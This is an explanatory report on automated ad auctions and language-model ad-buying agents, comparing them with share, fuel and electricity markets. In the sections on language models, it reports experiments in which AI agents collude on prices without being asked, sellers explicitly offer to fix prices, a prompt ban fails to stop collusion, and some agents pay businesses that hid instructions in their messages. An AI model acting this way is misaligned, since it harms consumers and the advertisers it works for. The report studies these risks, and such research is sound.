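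Su and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing 100,000 simulated users with 100,000 real records. The proportions of men and women were nearly identical, and in both sets customers with a higher membership level generally bought more. The simulated values also varied by time of day and product category much as the real ones did. However, the figures offered as proof of accuracy are hard to interpret because they compare a squared error with an unsquared measure of spread, which is in different units.

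These checks concern users and values, so they do not establish that the simulated agents bid like real ones or produce realistic prices. The simulator also assumes that every agent predicts values accurately, which leaves out one of the main sources of error in live markets.

Researchers can use a simulator to measure how far a market is from equilibrium, which is very hard to do in the field. In *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints*, Mou, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 agents and 70,000 impressions in AuctionNet. They calculated how much value any one agent could gain by changing its own multiplier. With a standard method that treats rivals' bids as fixed, the largest possible gain equaled 16.6% of the value of the whole market, so the agents were far from equilibrium.

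Mou and colleagues then calculated all the multipliers together. At one setting, this cut the largest possible gain to 9.8% of total value and raised total value by about 5%. At another, total value rose by 18%, but the largest possible gain was 14%, so the market was less stable. Only a company that runs all the agents could use this method, so it can't be used on the open exchange.

### When everyone adopts the winning method

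Developers often test a new bidding method by giving it to one agent and replaying rivals' past bids. The rivals can't respond, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they also adopted the method. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses AuctionNet's data but lets all 48 agents bid against one another. In one set of runs, all the agents use the same method. In another, half use the method under test and half use Decision Transformer, a reference method that chooses its next adjustment by continuing a sequence of past results.

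GAVE, a method that builds on Decision Transformer, brought its users the most conversions when half the agents adopted it, but ranked fourth of nine methods when all of them did. The table gives average conversions per advertiser.

| Method under test | Its users, half adopt | All advertisers, half adopt | All advertisers, all adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVE | 356 | 330 | 335 |
| BidFlow | 347 | 348 | 359 |
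| GAS | 340 | 348 | 353 |
| Decision Transformer | – | – | 348 |

When all 48 advertisers used Decision Transformer, the average was 348. Moving half of them to GAVE lowered it to 330, so GAVE's users did well largely at their rivals' expense. When all 48 used GAVE, they spent their entire budgets and paid an average of 14% more per conversion than their targets allowed. A platform that chose GAVE based on its users' results in the half-and-half test would have ended up with fewer conversions than it started with.

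BidFlow, the researchers' new method, showed the opposite pattern. Its users gained no advantage over their rivals when half the market adopted it, but the market produced the most conversions when everyone did. A platform relying on an ordinary A/B test might therefore have rejected it.

These figures are averages of five runs, without margins of error, and PlatformBid doesn't test what happens when a single agent adopts a method. The ranking also changed in a second data set, where conversions were much rarer. There, BidFlow was again best when everyone used it, but when half did, the average for all advertisers was lower than with any other method except the simplest controller.

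The designers also had to add a price floor, at 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original data, to stop agents from holding bids down together. The floor makes the simulator less useful for studying collusion, because it limits how far prices can fall.

Kuaishou, the video platform where several of PlatformBid's designers work, compared BidFlow with its existing version of Decision Transformer for 13 days. Each method ran in a separate environment with a third of the traffic. With BidFlow, advertisers' spending was 0.30% higher and the designers' measure of conversions was 0.68% higher. In the simulation, conversions had risen by about 3% when everyone switched. The live comparison was harder for BidFlow because Kuaishou had heavily tuned its existing method, but the result suggests that a simulator can correctly predict the direction of an effect even when it gets the size wrong.

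### What outsiders cannot see

Most of this research relied on a platform's private data or on its employees. Outsiders rarely know what an impression is worth to a bidder. Bichler and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell from field data whether bids are in equilibrium. Even a platform can only estimate these values, and its estimates may be wrong.

Losing bids are just as important and almost as hard to get. Goke and colleagues had none, so they could see prices rise and fall but could not test directly whether each bidder had shaded its bids enough. Alcobendas, who works at Yahoo, and Zeithammer could test this because they had the highest rival bid in each auction.

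A bidder can't fill this gap from its own record of wins and losses. It tends to bid low when competition is weak, so its low bids win more often than they would on the impressions where it usually bids high. Google's exchange tells bidders the lowest bid that would have won, but it doesn't publish this information. Researchers were able to document the bid cycles on Overture in such detail because they had every bid.

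The agents' code and settings are also private. The agents in AuctionNet and PlatformBid use published algorithms, but outsiders can't check how closely these resemble the software that firms run. Researchers with access have to leave some details out of their papers. Shi and colleagues withheld the size of the ad credits and the rules for receiving them, and Alcobendas and Zeithammer could not name the platform or the date of its switch.

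## What changes when language models buy the ads?

A language model can plan an ad campaign, choose where to run it and negotiate with a seller's agent. It is poorly suited to pricing single impressions, because each one costs a fraction of a cent and the bid is due within a fraction of a second. Ad buying has therefore split into two layers. Numerical agents like those described so far still bid on each impression, while language-model agents have begun to choose the budgets, targets and sites for them.

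The cost of running a model is part of the reason. In the pricing experiment in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced an average of 112 tokens (short pieces of text) per decision. At $5 per million tokens, that is about 0.056 cents per decision. An ad impression costs half a cent at $5 per thousand impressions. An agent that won one auction in ten would spend more on generating its bids than on the ads. Some models are far cheaper, but they would still have to reply before the exchange's deadline.

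### Decisions that agents can now make

In October 2025, a group of companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard for messages between advertising agents. AdCP covers steps that come before any auction. An advertiser's agent can ask a seller's agent what ad space it has, buy some of that space, have ads made, pick an audience, and later request a report on delivery. Each purchase consists of packages with their own products and budgets. According to PPC Land, an assistant such as Claude can take these steps directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools.

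Scope3, an ad technology company whose platform uses AdCP, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to buy $10,000 of ads from the sports network ESPN. Claude drafts an order with a daily cap of $500, even pacing, and a price of $28 per thousand impressions plus $2 per thousand for audience data. That would buy about 333,000 impressions over at least 20 days. The user specified only the seller, the amount and the campaign, so software filled in the daily cap and the pacing.

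This order has a set price and needs no auction. When ads are sold by auction, the bidding agent follows the language model's instructions. If the model enters a target of $50 per sale when the advertiser meant $5, the bidding agent will aim for $50. Advertisers can also automate only the bidding, as when a person plans a campaign in ChatGPT and keeps the automated default.

### Who approves a purchase

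The seller decides whether a person has to approve an order. Prebid's *create_media_buy*, part of the documentation for an open-source sales agent, shows a $50,000 order for car ads marked as waiting for approval. An order also waits if its ads are missing or unapproved, or if the campaign starts on a later date. Otherwise, Prebid activates the order immediately. A seller that doesn't require manual approval may therefore accept an agent's order without anyone reviewing it. Scope3 shows a purchase from several sellers as pending until all of them approve it.

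AdCP handles identity through account records, which identify the buyer and who gets the bill, and through a file that each brand publishes at a standard web address. An advertiser can set a budget for each package and register a plan with a total budget. A separate governance agent then checks proposed purchases against the plan. It can approve a purchase, attach conditions or deny it, and it must explain its decision. It can also warn that the budget is nearly used up. These checks were still experimental in version 3.0 of AdCP, and they work only with sellers that opt in.

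The plan's balance changes only when an agent reports a completed purchase, so it can be out of date. Suppose a plan has $10,000 left and two agents each ask to spend $8,000. If the second check happens before the first agent reports its purchase, both orders could pass, unless the governance agent sets money aside when it approves an order. Numerical agents have the same problem, but a single order from a language model can be much larger than a bid for one impression.

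### Outside software inside the auction

The Agentic RTB Framework (ARTF) applies to the lower layer. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, declared it final on August 12, 2026. ARTF lets a DSP, a data provider or a fraud-detection firm run its software on an exchange's computers, inside a sealed package called a container. This saves the time messages would spend crossing the internet. IAB Tech Lab puts the saving at 90%, but no independent measurement supports that figure.

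According to PPC Land, the exchange sends the container as much of the bid request as it chooses, and is supposed to remove private and competitive information first. The container returns proposed changes, such as a different bid, an extra audience label or a new reserve price for a deal. The exchange decides which changes to apply and doesn't have to report its decisions to the container.

Because the exchange accepts or rejects each change separately, the result can be inconsistent. For example, a container might propose adding a new deal and then raising that deal's reserve price to $8. If the exchange accepts only the first change, the deal goes on sale without the $8 reserve price. ARTF doesn't check whether the altered request still makes sense.

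ARTF leaves little room for language models during the auction, despite the word "agentic" in its name. In April 2026, the DSP Bedrock Platform began running its entire bidder inside Index Exchange, which says it allows less than five milliseconds for a reply. No person can approve anything that quickly, so ARTF isolates software in containers. Each container declares its vendor, its owner and the kinds of change it may propose. It can communicate only with its host unless the two companies agree on an exception.

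Index Exchange also verifies a digital signature on each partner's container. The signature identifies the supplier but not the reasons for its bids, and neither company can inspect the decisions made inside the container. Isolation could also lead a DSP to overspend if it runs copies of its bidder in several exchanges and is slow to update each copy with the others' spending.

AdCP partly competes with IAB Tech Lab's wider set of agent standards. The Current (2025) reports that IAB Tech Lab's chief executive, Anthony Katsur, objected to AdCP, saying the industry didn't need "another industry trade group". By August 2026, another IAB Tech Lab executive had counted thirteen functions that both sets of standards cover, so an advertiser's agent may need to support both.

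### How many campaigns agents run

The ad exchange company PubMatic launched an agent system called AgenticOS in January 2026. AdExchanger's *PubMatic Is All In On Agentic AI* reports the company's count of more than 250 agent-run campaigns since then. PubMatic has an interest in promoting these campaigns, because it earns extra fees from AgenticOS and its revenue fell 6% in the last quarter of 2025.

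AdExchanger's *PubMatic’s Agentic AI Is Going Beyond Direct Deals* gives a narrower count of more than 30 campaigns that ran autonomously from start to finish, in addition to more than 1,000 direct deals with publishers. People therefore probably still do some of the work in many "agentic" campaigns. In a press release on Business Wire, PubMatic describes a streaming-television campaign in the Netherlands, run by the agency Abovo Maxlead, as one of Europe's first fully autonomous campaigns between agents. PubMatic reports that the campaign improved costs, prices and speed.

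These counts don't measure how much money the agents controlled or how often they made mistakes. In one documented failure of generative AI in live advertising, Meta's tools showed customers discounts that advertisers hadn't approved. Numerical bidding agents can overpay for ads, but they can't make this kind of mistake because they don't communicate with customers.

### How language models bid

Experiments give a better idea of how language models behave in auctions. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models, usually with three bidders and 15 rounds. Each agent wrote a plan, received a random value for the prize and placed a bid. It then saw everyone's bids and its own profit, and could revise its plan.

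In second-price auctions, where the best strategy is to bid one's full value, the agents often bid less, and they underbid more than people do in laboratory experiments. In first-price auctions, the agents, like people, bid more than a profit-seeking bidder would in equilibrium. The agents come closer to the best strategy when the price rises step by step and they only have to decide when to drop out.

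The agents also suffered from the winner's curse, which affects auctions where the prize is worth the same to everyone but each bidder can only estimate its value. Suppose the prize is worth $10, and three bidders estimate $8, $11 and $13. If each bids its estimate in a second-price auction, the third bidder wins, pays $11 and loses $1. A careful bidder would bid below its estimate, because the highest estimate is probably too high. The curse was worse with more bidders, as it is with people. Advertisers could face it when several want the same customer and rely on uncertain predictions.

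In auctions modeled on eBay, with a fixed closing time, many agents waited until the last moment to bid, as human buyers do, without being prompted to. Extending the auction whenever someone bid late greatly reduced this. A numerical agent would have to discover the tactic by trial and error, but a language model may have learned it from text about auctions.

### One sentence in the prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 agents keep bids low in first-price auctions, as Q-learning agents did in simulations. Two agents bid for an item worth the same amount, v, to both. After each of 300 rounds, they learned whether they had won and what bid would have been enough to win.

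Every prompt made long-run profit the top priority and told the agents to explore many strategies. In half of the 24 runs, the prompt added that lower bids lead to lower payments and so to higher profits when the agent wins. In the other half, it added that higher bids are more likely to win.

Both reminders are true, but agents earned an average of 0.115v with the first and only 0.006v with the second. Since one of the two agents always wins, the seller received about 77% of the item's value with the first reminder and 99% with the second. There were only 12 runs with each prompt, but the difference in profit was statistically significant.

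Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning agents kept bids much lower, but competed once they knew the lowest bid that would have won. The GPT-4 agents had this information too and still bid low with the first prompt, so disclosing it may not protect sellers from language models.

An advertiser could easily give its agent a similar reminder by asking it to keep costs down. If many advertisers did so, prices could fall without any agreement among the advertisers, and no individual prompt would look suspicious.

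### Plans to avoid a price war

Fish and colleagues investigated the reasons in a larger experiment with two sellers, also using GPT-4. After each round, the agents wrote plans and insights for the next one. Prices were above the competitive level with both main prompts. They were highest when the prompt repeated the goal of long-run profit and didn't mention that a lower price usually brings more sales.

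In some plans, the agents warned against starting a price war. To find out whether such plans affected prices, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and had the agent choose its price again. In 3,024 such tests, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and the cost of the product. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

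These agents could give up a sale today to avoid lower prices tomorrow. Nisan and Zerah's proof doesn't cover agents with such foresight. A Q-learning agent can develop it only through long trial and error, but a language model can plan for a price war it has never been in.

Telling the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit didn't make them compete. The average price was 1.685 with that instruction and 1.689 without it, and the agents that received it mentioned price wars more often. When the two sellers used different prompts, the one whose prompt mentioned the benefits of a lower price earned more than its rival.

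### Agents with a message channel

Numerical agents influence one another only through bids and prices, but language models can also negotiate in words. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated markets in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded over eight rounds. Matched buyers and sellers traded at the midpoint between bid and asking price. The agents could send messages or stay silent, and their prompts didn't suggest what to write about.

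Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices and to take turns winning. OpenAI's language model o3 then read each game's records and rated the illegality of the agents' conduct from 0 to 10. It gave a score of 7 or more in 75% of games for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 19% for Grok 3 Beta.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. The model that scored the games was also one of the models under test, and 51% of its own games scored 7 or above. Some high scores went to a buyer and a seller who had agreed on a price. In one case, a Claude Opus 4 seller asked for 40 and told the buyer to bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. In many markets that would be ordinary bargaining, but here it helped the pair avoid competition. The agents were also told that another system handled risk and broader strategy, which may have made them less cautious. Even so, some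 sellers explicitly offered to fix prices with each other, though nobody had asked them to.

AdCP's main tasks connect advertisers with sellers and data providers, not with rival advertisers. But one seller's agent may deal with several rival advertisers and could reveal one's plans to another. In some of the simulated markets, the researchers blocked messages between agents in the same role, and some sellers then coordinated with buyers.

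A ban in the prompt may not be enough to prevent collusion. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such a ban in 2026 on pairs of newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) that chose how much to sell. The ban didn't reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement system did.

### Different models in one market

Rival firms on the open exchange write their own numerical bidding software, but their language-model agents could be more alike, because many firms may build on the same few models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tests whether a mix of models increases competition. In each run, four sellers powered by the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, with little or no reasoning, set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. The study tests 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of each.

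When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it, but customers didn't benefit, because the agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they drove buyers away.

Mixing the models did not significantly change collusion on average. Mixed markets with Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined, and those with Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. No market with two or more GPT agents settled.

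The agents that raised prices didn't gain the most. Gemini started with the highest prices, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The equivalent in an ad auction would be an agent that keeps its bids low while its rivals bid slightly more and win most of the impressions. But the experiment tested only sellers, so it doesn't establish that this would happen.

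### Persuasion by sellers

False data, such as sign-ups from bots, can mislead a numerical agent. A language model also reads text, some of it written by companies that want its owner's money. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. The customers' agents favored the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. Some models also paid businesses that hid instructions in their messages, while others resisted.

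A seller with poor ad space might win an order by replying first or by writing a persuasive description. A governance agent that checks only the budget would approve any such order the advertiser could afford.

The advertiser's own prompt can mislead an agent too. When Shah and colleagues falsely told agents that the best strategy in a second-price auction is to bid half of what the item is worth to them, the agents did worse, but they kept trying other strategies once they found that the advice was bad. Their bidding improved considerably when the prompt included instructions for checking whether a different bid would have earned more. Changing the prompt's language or currency made little difference.

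### Older and newer models

Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. They set reasoning to high and used the prompt that had previously led to the highest prices. The agents captured about 43% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits, so the more capable model still did not price competitively. Fish and colleagues did not repeat their auction experiment with GPT-5.2, so those results date from March 2024. They also mention a 2026 Andon Labs experiment in which newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, used other means of communication to collude.

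The sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* used more recent models, but only the cheapest versions. A firm whose agent manages a large budget might well choose a stronger model and let it reason longer. The GPT-5.2 result is more relevant to that case.

In these auction and pricing experiments, the language models chose every bid or price. In a live campaign, a model is more likely to set a target cost per sale and let a numerical agent place the bids. A model that tends to bid low could then set a low target, which would affect thousands of auctions at once. But if the campaign won too few impressions to spend its budget, the language model or a person might raise the target.

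## Do the lessons hold in other automated markets?

Software also trades shares, sells electricity and sets fuel prices. Share markets have suddenly collapsed in ways that nobody has documented in ad auctions. Fuel and electricity markets provide some of the best field evidence on whether pricing and bidding software weakens competition.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares was at one point down nearly 1,000 points, but ended the day down only 348. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the US securities and futures regulators' joint report on their investigation.

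Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale that also took price and time into account, the company needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

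High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts, so they soon started selling too. With few other buyers, they passed the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

All this trading made the fund company's algorithm sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, its 9% target meant selling 900. If high-frequency traders doubled the volume by trading with one another, the target rose to 1,800, although no new buyer had appeared. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

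At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's safety system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange restarted the market with an auction. Prices steadied and then rose, even though the fund company's algorithm kept selling for more than five minutes.

By then the fall had spread to individual shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related assets, had been buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Many firms' trading systems also stopped automatically after the large price moves, and some firms left the market altogether. The only bids then left for some sell orders were placeholders of a penny. The exchanges later canceled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

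Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades account by account in *The Flash Crash*. They found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Together with slower intermediaries, these traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The fund company's algorithm sold at the rate it was set to and the other programs reacted as usual, so the crash did not require a software malfunction.

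### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to an update that a technician copied to only seven of eight servers. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the setting that used to turn that code on.

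The old code filled a customer's order by sending many smaller ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once the order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the eighth server kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the update from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

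In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Other traders gained or lost as a result, but the cause was within one firm. The closest case in advertising is the mistaken order from Google's 2018 training exercise.

### Why ad auctions have no documented cascade

An advertiser can't resell an impression, so bidding agents can't pass impressions around as high-frequency traders did with E-minis, and they hold no stock that they might suddenly need to sell. A fall in price also tends to correct itself. A trader who sees a share fall may sell to avoid further losses, but a bidding agent that pays less than its return target allows will raise its bids. This is probably the main reason ad prices don't collapse as share prices did. Ad prices can still rise suddenly, because two agents that have lost their price caps can bid each other up without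 reselling anything.

Ad platforms link budgets to bidding, which limits how much an advertiser can lose. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't linked it to the software that sent orders. However, an ad budget caps spending rather than prices, and some advertisers set budgets far above what they expect to spend.

Price changes also spread less directly between ads than between shares. During the flash crash, arbitrageurs carried the fall from E-minis to shares almost at once. But nobody can buy impressions on a news site and sell them as impressions on a sports site. If sports impressions become more expensive, an agent that keeps buying them will use up its budget faster and may bid less for news impressions, while an agent that stops winning them will have money left and may bid more. These effects partly cancel out, and agents may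 take minutes or hours to adjust. However, a fault in shared software can reach every auction at once because it doesn't need to spread through prices.

Refunds are a weaker explanation. They reduce the harm after a failure but don't stop the failure from spreading, and share markets have a similar remedy, because exchanges can cancel trades. The prospect of cancellation can also make a crash worse. According to MarketWatch, uncertainty about which trades would stand affected firms' willingness to keep trading.

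Cascades may also have happened in ad auctions without outsiders noticing. The regulators published their findings on the flash crash within five months, using records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade. No outsider has comparable records for ads, so it is unclear whether agents were bidding one another up when Meta's prices jumped in February 2024. A short price collapse would be even harder to notice, because advertisers would see only an unusually cheap hour. The public record is therefore good evidence against long, market-wide collapses but poor evidence against brief ones.

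### Fuel prices in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. The stations must report their prices publicly, but not whether they use such software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that researchers identified likely users by looking for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as a user if at least two of these four changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

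Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted whether a station would adopt it from the share of its brand's stations that had. When a brand helps its stations pay for software, that help affects all of them, whatever the local conditions.

Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. The full study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), found no increase at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%. An earlier working paper by Assad reported smaller increases of 9% overall and 28% where both of two rivals adopted. Researchers still often quote the 28%.

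Margins didn't rise at stations without rivals, though they should have if the software had simply helped stations set better prices. Where every station in a market had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, which makes cutting prices less profitable. These findings are stronger field evidence of tacit collusion than any study of live ad auctions provides. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and they don't know whether local rivals used the same product. Clark and Ershov also know of no direct evidence that any software company or fuel brand acted anticompetitively.

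### Batteries that share a bidder

A newer study covers a market that works more like an ad auction. In Australia, large batteries store electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive in auctions held every five minutes. Owners set goals and limits, and autobidding software turns them into bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known.

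Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, tests whether the software protects the profits of other batteries it bids for, even if they belong to rival firms. The test assumes that a battery tries to maximize

own profit + λ × profit of rival-owned batteries with the same software

A battery with a λ of 0 bids to maximize only its own profit, and one with a λ of 1 gives the other batteries' profits the same weight as its own. Suppose offering extra power would earn a battery $100 more but lower the price and cost the others $150. It would offer the power with a λ of 0 and withhold it with a λ of 1. Eschenbaum estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth, then recalculated the auction with different bids to see which profitable sales the battery had passed up.

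In the evening peak, the estimated λ was close to 1 when one provider ran between roughly 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. There was no sign of the effect below 30%, and above 70% too few of the batteries had different owners for a reliable test. Eschenbaum also repeated the test with 500 made-up groups of batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The estimated cost to consumers is about $5.5 million a year (presumably Australian dollars), assuming other bids would have stayed the same.

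After a 2025 reform made more data on batteries' charge levels public, batteries responded better to shortages, but those running the same software also bid more alike. Telling ad bidders how much they needed to bid to win could have a similar drawback.

On a closed ad platform, one company may run nearly all the agents, far above the 30% threshold. But the platform earns more when its clients pay more, whereas a battery software provider presumably wants its clients to make more profit. An ad agency or independent DSP that bids for several rivals is a closer match to the battery provider. Prices in Google's search auctions fell after agencies merged, which fits the battery results well.

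### How strong is the case for collusion?

The measured effect was much smaller in a Brazilian case. Aprix, a pricing product for fuel stations, combined rivals' public prices with each client's private sales data and recommended a daily price, which the station manager had to approve. *Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a study by the economics department of CADE, Brazil's competition authority. The study found that gasoline prices at client stations rose 0.5% to 0.8% relative to other stations in the same towns. The department called the effect low and warned that it might have other causes.

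A rise of this size can still matter to a station. If a station keeps 10 cents of each dollar, a 1% price increase with unchanged costs raises its margin by 10%. The comparison may also understate the effect, because Aprix's clients competed with the stations in the control group, which could have raised their prices if the clients raised theirs. The same kind of interference distorts ad experiments.

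Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, stress that researchers still disagree about how much of a threat algorithmic collusion poses. Many simulations use Q-learning, but there is little evidence that firms commonly set prices with it. In some studies, collusion disappeared when the agents experimented more or moved to a market they had not trained in.

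People may also refuse to use software that colludes, or override it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithm colluded with copies of itself, but there was only limited evidence that it raised prices when adoption was voluntary. Participants repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from using it. The researchers note that firms might adopt such software more readily if they expected it to raise profits. Advertisers on a closed platform have less scope to override individual bids, because the agent bids too quickly for them to intervene.

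Software that holds down ad bids could benefit shoppers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that prices may be lower when algorithms set both prices and ad bids and consumers find it hard to search for products. This may be because sellers spend less on ads and pass on some of the savings.

The critics' points mainly weaken the idea that any two learning agents will collude. They apply less to the findings from Germany and Australia, which come from real markets and don't depend on Q-learning.

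### A wider scheme of risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three kinds of failure that can occur when many AI agents interact, and seven factors that can lead to them. In the table, "strong" means there is good evidence from live ad markets, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect or comes only from models and simulations.

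| Class | What it covers | Evidence from ad auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Weak: separate budget and target controllers can work against each other |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Weak: models show lost value, but nobody has measured it in a live market |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete | Strong for shared agencies, weak for independent agents |
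| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed cooperation | Weak: in models, advertisers can gain by misreporting budgets and targets |
| Network effects | Small changes or errors spread through connected agents | Strong for failures in shared software, weak for errors that spread between agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors harmful behavior | Weak: in a simulation, a method that helped its first users left everyone worse off |
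| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another cause feedback loops, cycles or chaos | Strong for cycles in early search auctions, weak for today's agents and for chaos |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or make harmful threats | None |
| Emergent agency | A group develops goals or abilities that its members lack | None |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attack | Weak: bots can mislead an agent, but no known attack has spread from agent to agent |

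Conflict is hard to judge in an ad auction because the agents are supposed to compete. A bidding war is a failure only if it wastes something, for example by giving impressions to advertisers that value them less. We can't infer much about the risks related to commitment and emergent agency from the lack of evidence. A bidding agent that can only submit a number can't make a promise, so we can't learn from its record whether more capable agents would keep one.

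Hammond and colleagues object that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. Ad auctions support this criticism, since a method can do well in an ordinary A/B test but badly once everyone uses it.

### Where ad auctions are a poor model

A bidding agent usually does little more than choose a multiplier. Hammond and colleagues are concerned with agents that can negotiate, deceive or write code, which can fail in many more ways. Language-model agents can also send one another messages, which numerical bidding agents don't do.

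A closed ad platform also has unusual power over its market. It can change the rules, the agents and the refunds, or shut the market down. A stock exchange can pause trading, but it doesn't write its traders' software. If personal assistants from many companies dealt directly with one another across the internet, perhaps nobody could stop them all. With a single operator, though, one bad update can affect every agent at once, a risk that a market of independent assistants might avoid. The open ad exchange is a better model for that kind of market, though a few large firms still handle much of its trade.

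Most harm in ad auctions is financial, so a platform can repair at least some of it with refunds. Unequal delivery of job and housing ads is an important exception. Hammond and colleagues mention AI systems that recommend actions to military commanders, where no later payment could undo a mistake. Even a strong record of recovery in advertising would therefore be weak evidence of safety in such settings.

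### Which safeguards do ad markets have?

Regulators require several safeguards in share trading that ad markets have only in a partial or voluntary form.

| Safeguard | Share and futures trading | Ad markets |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Automatic, after large price moves | Advertisers can pause campaigns and platforms can shut down services, but no automatic market-wide pause is publicly known |
| Position limits | Brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits | Budgets and, in some products, price caps |
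| Audit trails | Regulators can trace trades to accounts | Platforms keep records, but outsiders rarely see them |
| Pre-release tests | Brokers must have controls against faulty orders and review them regularly | Platforms run their own tests, mostly of business results |
| Reversal | Exchanges cancel clearly mistaken trades under set rules | Refunds, often at the platform's discretion |

After the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Such pauses would suit ad auctions badly, because ad prices normally vary widely and an impression is lost once the reader leaves the page. A price limit that lets other trading continue, which SEC staff also considered, would fit better. For example, a limit of three times the usual price would have prevented most of the price jump on Meta in February 2024.

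A budget works much like a broker's capital limit, but on a closed platform the same company runs the agent and enforces the limit, so a single fault could affect both. In April 2023, Meta's cost caps failed while its budget limits mostly seem to have held, which suggests that keeping the two controls separate helps.

Rules alone are not enough to prevent failures. Knight was subject to the rule on capital limits, and its chief executive had signed the required certificate five months before the failure. The SEC found that the certificate was defective and that Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if its order software malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011, when it mistakenly traded on test data, but it fixed only that problem. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the 2012 update could have prevented the much larger loss.

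Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish rivals for cutting prices. In its April 2026 settlement with Aprix's developer, CADE gained access to the software and can require an outside audit. The developer must also keep rival clients' data separate and notify CADE when its share of a town's market reaches 20%. That threshold is lower than the share at which Eschenbaum found an effect among batteries, though the two shares measure different things.

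Ad markets have few public equivalents. The closest is the outside review required by Meta's settlement over housing ads, but it covered who saw the ads, not whether the agents were raising one another's prices.
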